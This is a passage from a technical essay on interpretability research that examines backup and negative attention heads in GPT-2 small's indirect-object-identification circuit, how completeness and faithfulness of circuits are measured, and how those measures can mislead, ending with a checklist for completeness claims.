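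They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the check shows that the response is smooth, but not that a straight line describes it best. A slightly curved line fitted much better but barely changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

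Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does.

They repeated the test on IOI by exchanging the two names in each sentence and giving name movers 9.6 and 9.9 a range of doses. Ten heads from the circuit come late enough to respond:

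| Head | Role | Slope γ | Reliable straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | possible backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no, slope too small |
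| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no, slope too small |

Head 11.6 is not one of Wang and colleagues' eight backups, but Gong and colleagues included it in the list they built from the intact model alone. A good explanation for the curve of 11.10 is that much of the name movers' influence on that head passes through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became a straight line. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two heads affect each other.

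All seven reliable slopes are negative, so Ahmad and colleagues call all seven heads counterweights. The word fits head 10.7 well but is misleading for head 10.0, a name mover that supports the right answer in the intact model.

The evidence is also limited. The main experiment covers one task and one answer position, and the IOI test covers ten heads in one small model. The count of seven depends partly on the reference value, since all ten heads passed the test for a nonzero slope when a different value was used.

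### Recruited by failure or coupled all along?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the loss of the name movers "recruits" them. Ahmad and colleagues think nothing is recruited, because the same dependence operates in the intact model. Both groups agree that the later heads change the output, and that single knockouts understate the importance of the components these heads compensate for.

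Gong and colleagues' measurements don't fit the strict version of either account. Removing the name movers raises the eight backups' direct contribution from +0.57 to +1.68, so as a group they were already supplying about a third of their eventual contribution. Dormant heads would have started at 0, and heads that mainly acted in opposition would have started below 0.

The disagreement is also partly about words. In Gong and colleagues' formula, q + (1 − q)b, the backup supplies (1 − q)b. As the primary signal q fades from 1 to 0, this contribution rises linearly from 0 to b. A perfectly dormant backup can therefore have a standing coupling of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe. The remaining factual questions are whether a head supports, opposes or ignores the right answer in the intact model, and whether it responds in proportion to the loss or switches on at some threshold.

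McDougall and colleagues had already found signs that these heads are coupled through their weights. When a name mover copies a name, it makes the backup heads attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more. The backups raise the name's logit and the negative heads lower it, so changes in both groups favor the right answer when the name mover is removed. This fits the results of Ahmad and colleagues, who found a link between a head's response and the weights that determine where it attends, but found none for the weights that determine what it copies.

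Yet the backups may be responding to something other than the name itself. When McDougall and colleagues changed the name movers' output with the normalisation held fixed, the part that directly raises the logit of "Mary" had little influence on most backup heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that has performed a task may also leave a signal that the task is done, which suppresses later heads capable of the same task. In support, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names.

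Ahmad and colleagues' IOI test would largely fail to detect a signal like this. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers promote, but they promote a name in both sentences. Every dose preserves whatever the two sentences have in common, including any signal that a name has already been promoted. This could explain why head 10.6 barely responded to the exchange, even though its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers. The experiments also differed in that Gong and colleagues removed three name movers instead of two and measured direct rather than total effects.

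Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

### A test for switching on

The steady rise that Gong and colleagues saw when they weakened the name movers in steps suggests that the backups respond in proportion to the weakening rather than switching on at some threshold. The size of the backups' outputs also rose by 3% to 4% of its intact value at each step.

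However, these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and averaging can make heads that switch on abruptly look as if they respond linearly. Suppose four heads switch on when the primary has lost 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its signal. At losses of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the share of heads switched on equals the loss, so the points fall on a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each head separately, but they averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs, so a head with a different threshold on each prompt could still look linear.

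A more decisive experiment would trace one head on one prompt at a time:

1. Weaken the primary set in steps of 5%, once towards zero and once towards its value on a sentence with the names exchanged. Only weakening towards zero removes a signal that the two sentences share.
2. Hold the normalisation at its intact values.
3. Record the candidate's direct effect at each step, first with the other later components free to respond and then with them frozen. If a curve straightens when they are frozen, as 11.10's did when 10.7 was controlled, the bend came from another component.
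4. Fit a straight line and a curve with a threshold to half of the steps, and compare their predictions for the rest.

The explanations predict different curves. The table shows the candidate's contribution as the primary set loses its signal:

| What the candidate does | 0% lost | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, normalisation free | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
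| Nothing new, normalisation fixed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Opposes less | −1 | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Already helps, then helps more | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Idle, then responds in proportion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Idle, then switches on | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |

The first row, from the (4, 3) example, is almost straight, so a straight line is poor evidence of a standing coupling unless the normalisation is fixed. In the last row, a head moves its attention from one position to another as the first position goes from 8 points ahead to 8 behind. An ordinary attention head can therefore behave much like a switch without any special mechanism for detecting failure.

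The answer affects how researchers should search for backups. If backups respond proportionally, weakening the primary set by 10% would reveal them while keeping the network close to its normal state. With that weakening, the proportional backup in the table would contribute 0.1, but the one that switches on would contribute only 0.002. A researcher would probably miss the second without a much larger removal.

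## Checking that the set is complete

After finding a circuit and confirming some of its backups, a researcher still has to check whether any components are missing. The usual test is to run the circuit on its own, but in a redundant network a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly while leaving out half of the components that support it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a circuit. In their notation, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(S) is the average logit difference when the heads in S work normally and all others are mean-ablated. C∖K is C without the components in K.

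- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model stay alike under the same knockouts, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of circuit components. They call this gap the *incompleteness score*.
- **Minimality:** every component matters in at least one setting. For each component v, there is a set K of other circuit components for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

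In the either-or network, three possible circuits give these results:

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness score | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1, when K is {A} | yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | yes |
| A, B and an idle component | 0 | 0 | no |

A alone outputs 1, as the whole network does, so it is a faithful circuit. But the circuit is incomplete, because removing A leaves it empty while the network still outputs 1 through B.

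The circuit with both components counts as minimal because A matters once B is removed. It would not be minimal under the definitions used in pruning, since A is enough alone. It would also fail the test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), under which a connection is unnecessary if removing it does not significantly change the circuit's performance. A researcher who wants to keep substitutes in the circuit needs the conditional definition of minimality.

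### How the IOI circuit did

The 26-head IOI circuit is fairly faithful. Its logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose sets K in three ways:

- They drew ten sets at random.
- They removed each class of heads, such as all the name movers.
- They built sets one head at a time with a greedy search, which considered ten randomly chosen heads at each step and added the one with the largest effect.

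The random sets and the classes gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets scoring up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test. One of the greedy sets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues could not explain what such mixed sets had in common.

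Ten random sets are a small sample. Even if all ten pass, up to a quarter of all possible sets could still fail, at 95% confidence. The greedy search may also have missed worse cases. The paper's main text says the search maximised the incompleteness score, but the pseudocode in the appendix maximises the change in the circuit's own logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was at least as good as the full circuit. Knocking out random sets and whole classes of components showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working after knockouts that disabled the circuit. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits did about equally badly, so adding the backups had fixed the failures that the researchers knew to look for but not the worst ones.

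All 26 heads passed the minimality test, with scores of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is easy to pass, since a head needs only one favourable set K. With the name movers and negative heads removed, the logit difference was just 0.45, and removing either backup 9.0 or backup 11.9 lowered it to 0.41. Because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. With the other two name movers gone, removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

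### Why the scores can mislead

The figure of 87% depends on how the researchers measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in several reasonable ways. The score rose when they replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100% in the version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. The score fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence.

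The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. But its scores on the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On real prompts the spread was much wider, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average even if it far exceeds the model's logit difference on some prompts and falls well short on others.

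Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In one small model with a known program, a connection carries the positions of the tokens. Resampling leaves these unchanged because they are the same for every prompt, while zero ablation destroys them. The circuit therefore needs the connection under zero ablation but not under resampling. Neither result is wrong, so anyone who claims that a circuit is complete has to say which ablation they used.

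More lenient scoring can also hide missing parts. If a circuit contains one connection from a head, some researchers leave all of that head's outgoing connections intact during the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Faithfulness scores above 1, the score that would match the full model, usually suggest that a circuit lacks components that oppose the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and gives the absence of such components as the likely explanation.

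Opposition also distorts the test of removing the circuit from the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with their values on three-name sentences:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| the 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| the 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| all 144 | 3.68 |

Removing every head did less damage than removing the circuit alone for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. The other 118 heads push towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone, so removing them as well undoes part of the damage.

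The 118 heads outside the circuit could include several that support the right name, outweighed by others that oppose it, so the result doesn't show that these 118 heads contain no backups. The ratio of 4.75 to 3.68 also doesn't mean that the circuit accounts for 129% of what all the heads do together.

As a completeness test, this experiment sets K to the whole circuit. The incompleteness score is 1.07, but the model without K does worse than the empty circuit, whereas a missing backup would make it do better. Researchers should therefore record the sign of F(M∖K) − F(C∖K) as well as its size.

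The faithfulness gap of 1.44 is also about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. The method probably explains the difference, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues used replacement values from individual sentences instead of averages, and applied them at every position.

### When several circuits are equally good

A faithful circuit may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible sub-network on its own. They found 85 that got every answer right. The neurons in each of these could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways on average.

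As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

A network can have many working circuits without any redundancy. If A alone performs the task and six other components are idle, A works with any combination of the six, which gives 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits even though nothing can replace A. Checking which components the circuits share is more useful than counting the circuits. A component that appears in every working circuit has no substitute. One that is absent from some circuits is either replaceable or unnecessary, and conditional knockouts can show which.

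Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar variety in language models. The models' main task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. The researchers used ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies and three fresh samples of prompts for each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

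| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

An overlap of 0.446 between two circuits of similar size means that they share about 62% of their connections, and 0.385 means about 56%. Drawing new prompts of the same kind therefore changed roughly 40% of the connections in the two larger models, and changing the word frequency added little. The differences between circuits also reflected little difference in function, since connections that ACDC selected for only one frequency improved accuracy at the other frequencies by 81–97% as much as at their own. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

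Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so they are not spare copies of one another. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The connections shared by *all* conditions recovered only 14–71% across the five models. The copying mechanism therefore seems to have an indispensable core, plus other connections that matter together but can partly substitute for each other.

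Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which is a good way to find the stable part of a circuit but tends to miss substitutes. If each run keeps one of three interchangeable connections at random, each appears in about a third of the runs, and a majority vote discards all three. A researcher looking for masked components should start with every connection that any run selected and test the unstable ones together.

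Agreement between runs does not prove that a circuit is unique. A gradient method can give the same ranking every time and still miss substitute components.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts or controls the behaviour well enough. That is reasonable for predicting what the intact model will do, but not for removing an ability, because an alternative outside the chosen circuit could preserve it.

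### Deleting the circuit and searching again

One direct way to look for an alternative to a circuit is to delete it and repeat the search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for how a model predicts whether a noun should be animate. For example, the next noun should be a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". They scored the model's preference as the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

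They ranked connections in four models with an integrated-gradients method and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference for a person the circuit restores, where 0 is none and 1 is all. They then deleted either the whole circuit or only its 20 top-ranked connections, and searched again.

| Model | Faithfulness of the full model without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the whole circuit |
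|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

The second search found almost nothing. Punzo and colleagues take this as further evidence that the original connections are necessary, but add that a diffuse backup could still exist. It might involve a much larger set of connections, or appear only with other prompts or another measure.

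The second search also adds less evidence than it seems to, because removing the 20 connections had already brought the full model's score close to zero, and the best new circuits scored about the same as the remaining model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the knockout. It is fairly strong, since removing any of the other tested sets of 20 highly ranked connections left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher.

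But removing a whole circuit can disable its backups too. One of the most important connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and a backup later in the model may need the same information. Small networks show the problem:

| Network | Circuit found | Output if only A is removed | Second search after deleting the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | A | 1 | finds B |
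| S feeds both A and B, and either is enough | S and A | 1 | finds nothing |
| Any two of A, B and C are enough | A and B | 1 | finds nothing |

In all three networks, another component takes over when A is removed, but the second search finds it only in the top row. A completeness test with K set to {A} shows that a backup exists in all three, because the circuit fails without A but the network does not. Deleting one stage of a circuit at a time and searching again after each deletion is therefore better. In the IOI circuit, for example, this means removing the name movers while leaving the S-inhibition heads in place.

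### Circuits after further training

A completeness result applies to one set of weights, and developers often train a model further after researchers have studied it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment, and extracted the circuit repeatedly as training went on. They measured how far it had moved by

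circuit distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|, summed over all connections,

where the effect is the change in the output when patching one connection.

The circuits changed substantially during training, even on tasks that a model already did well. Their attention heads changed much more than their MLP layers. The researchers conclude that a circuit found before training is an unreliable guide to which components to update. They think methods that rely on such circuits have looked successful partly because people mostly use them to edit facts, which depend more on the stabler MLP layers.

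Because of redundancy, a component's measured effect can change even when the component does not. If further training disables B in the either-or network, A's effect rises from 0 to 1 and the circuit distance is 1. Some of the measured distance could also come from the extraction, since repeated extractions from an unchanged model can select different connections. A fair test would compare the change during training with the variation between repeated extractions at a single point in training. Researchers need to repeat the search for backups after further training, because a component that was safe to remove may have lost its substitute.

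### A checklist

Before claiming that a set of components is complete, a researcher should run at least these checks:

| Check | How to run it | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random controls | Remove many other sets with the same number of components, in similar layers and with similar individual effects | That any set of this size and strength would do as much damage |
| Held-out prompts | Test on new prompts of the same kind, then on different wording, and report the spread as well as the average | That the set fits only the prompts used to find it |
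| Second ablation method | Repeat the main tests with another replacement value | That the result comes from one choice of replacement |
| Unrelated behaviour | Remove the set and measure predictions on ordinary text and other tasks | That the set is a general bottleneck and not specific to the behaviour |
| Conditional knockouts | Remove single components, whole groups and sets from a greedy search, from both the circuit and the model | That the circuit and the model respond differently to those removals |

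The animacy circuits show why different wording matters. On new sentences with names as the possible answers, GPT-2 small was right 86% of the time, but its circuit was right only 5% of the time. Other parts of the model must have been producing the correct answers on those sentences.

The check on unrelated behaviour matters most when a set includes early components. Removing only the first MLP layer made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name on the IOI task, so a knockout that cuts off this layer could damage many abilities.

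Each outcome supports a limited claim:

| Outcome | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The circuit reproduces the behaviour | These components are enough, for these prompts and this ablation |
| Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and matched controls do not | The behaviour depends on something in the set, though single members may still have substitutes |
| After removing K, the model does much better than the circuit | Components outside the circuit support the behaviour when K is missing |
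| After removing K, the model does much worse than the circuit | Components outside the circuit oppose the behaviour when K is missing |
| A second search finds another working circuit | The model has an alternative that works without the deleted parts |
| A second search finds nothing | This method found no separate alternative that works without the deleted parts |

If n randomly chosen sets all pass the completeness test, the share of sets that would fail is probably below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 sets. Such a null result needs the most care because the sets that fail can still be the important ones, as the greedy search on the IOI circuit showed.

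A null result also means little unless the same procedure can find a backup that is known to exist. A researcher could test it on the IOI circuit with the known backups left out of the set, or on a small network trained to have two interchangeable parts. If the procedure finds those, the researcher can report the smallest effect it detects and claim that the new model probably has no backup of that kind with a larger effect.
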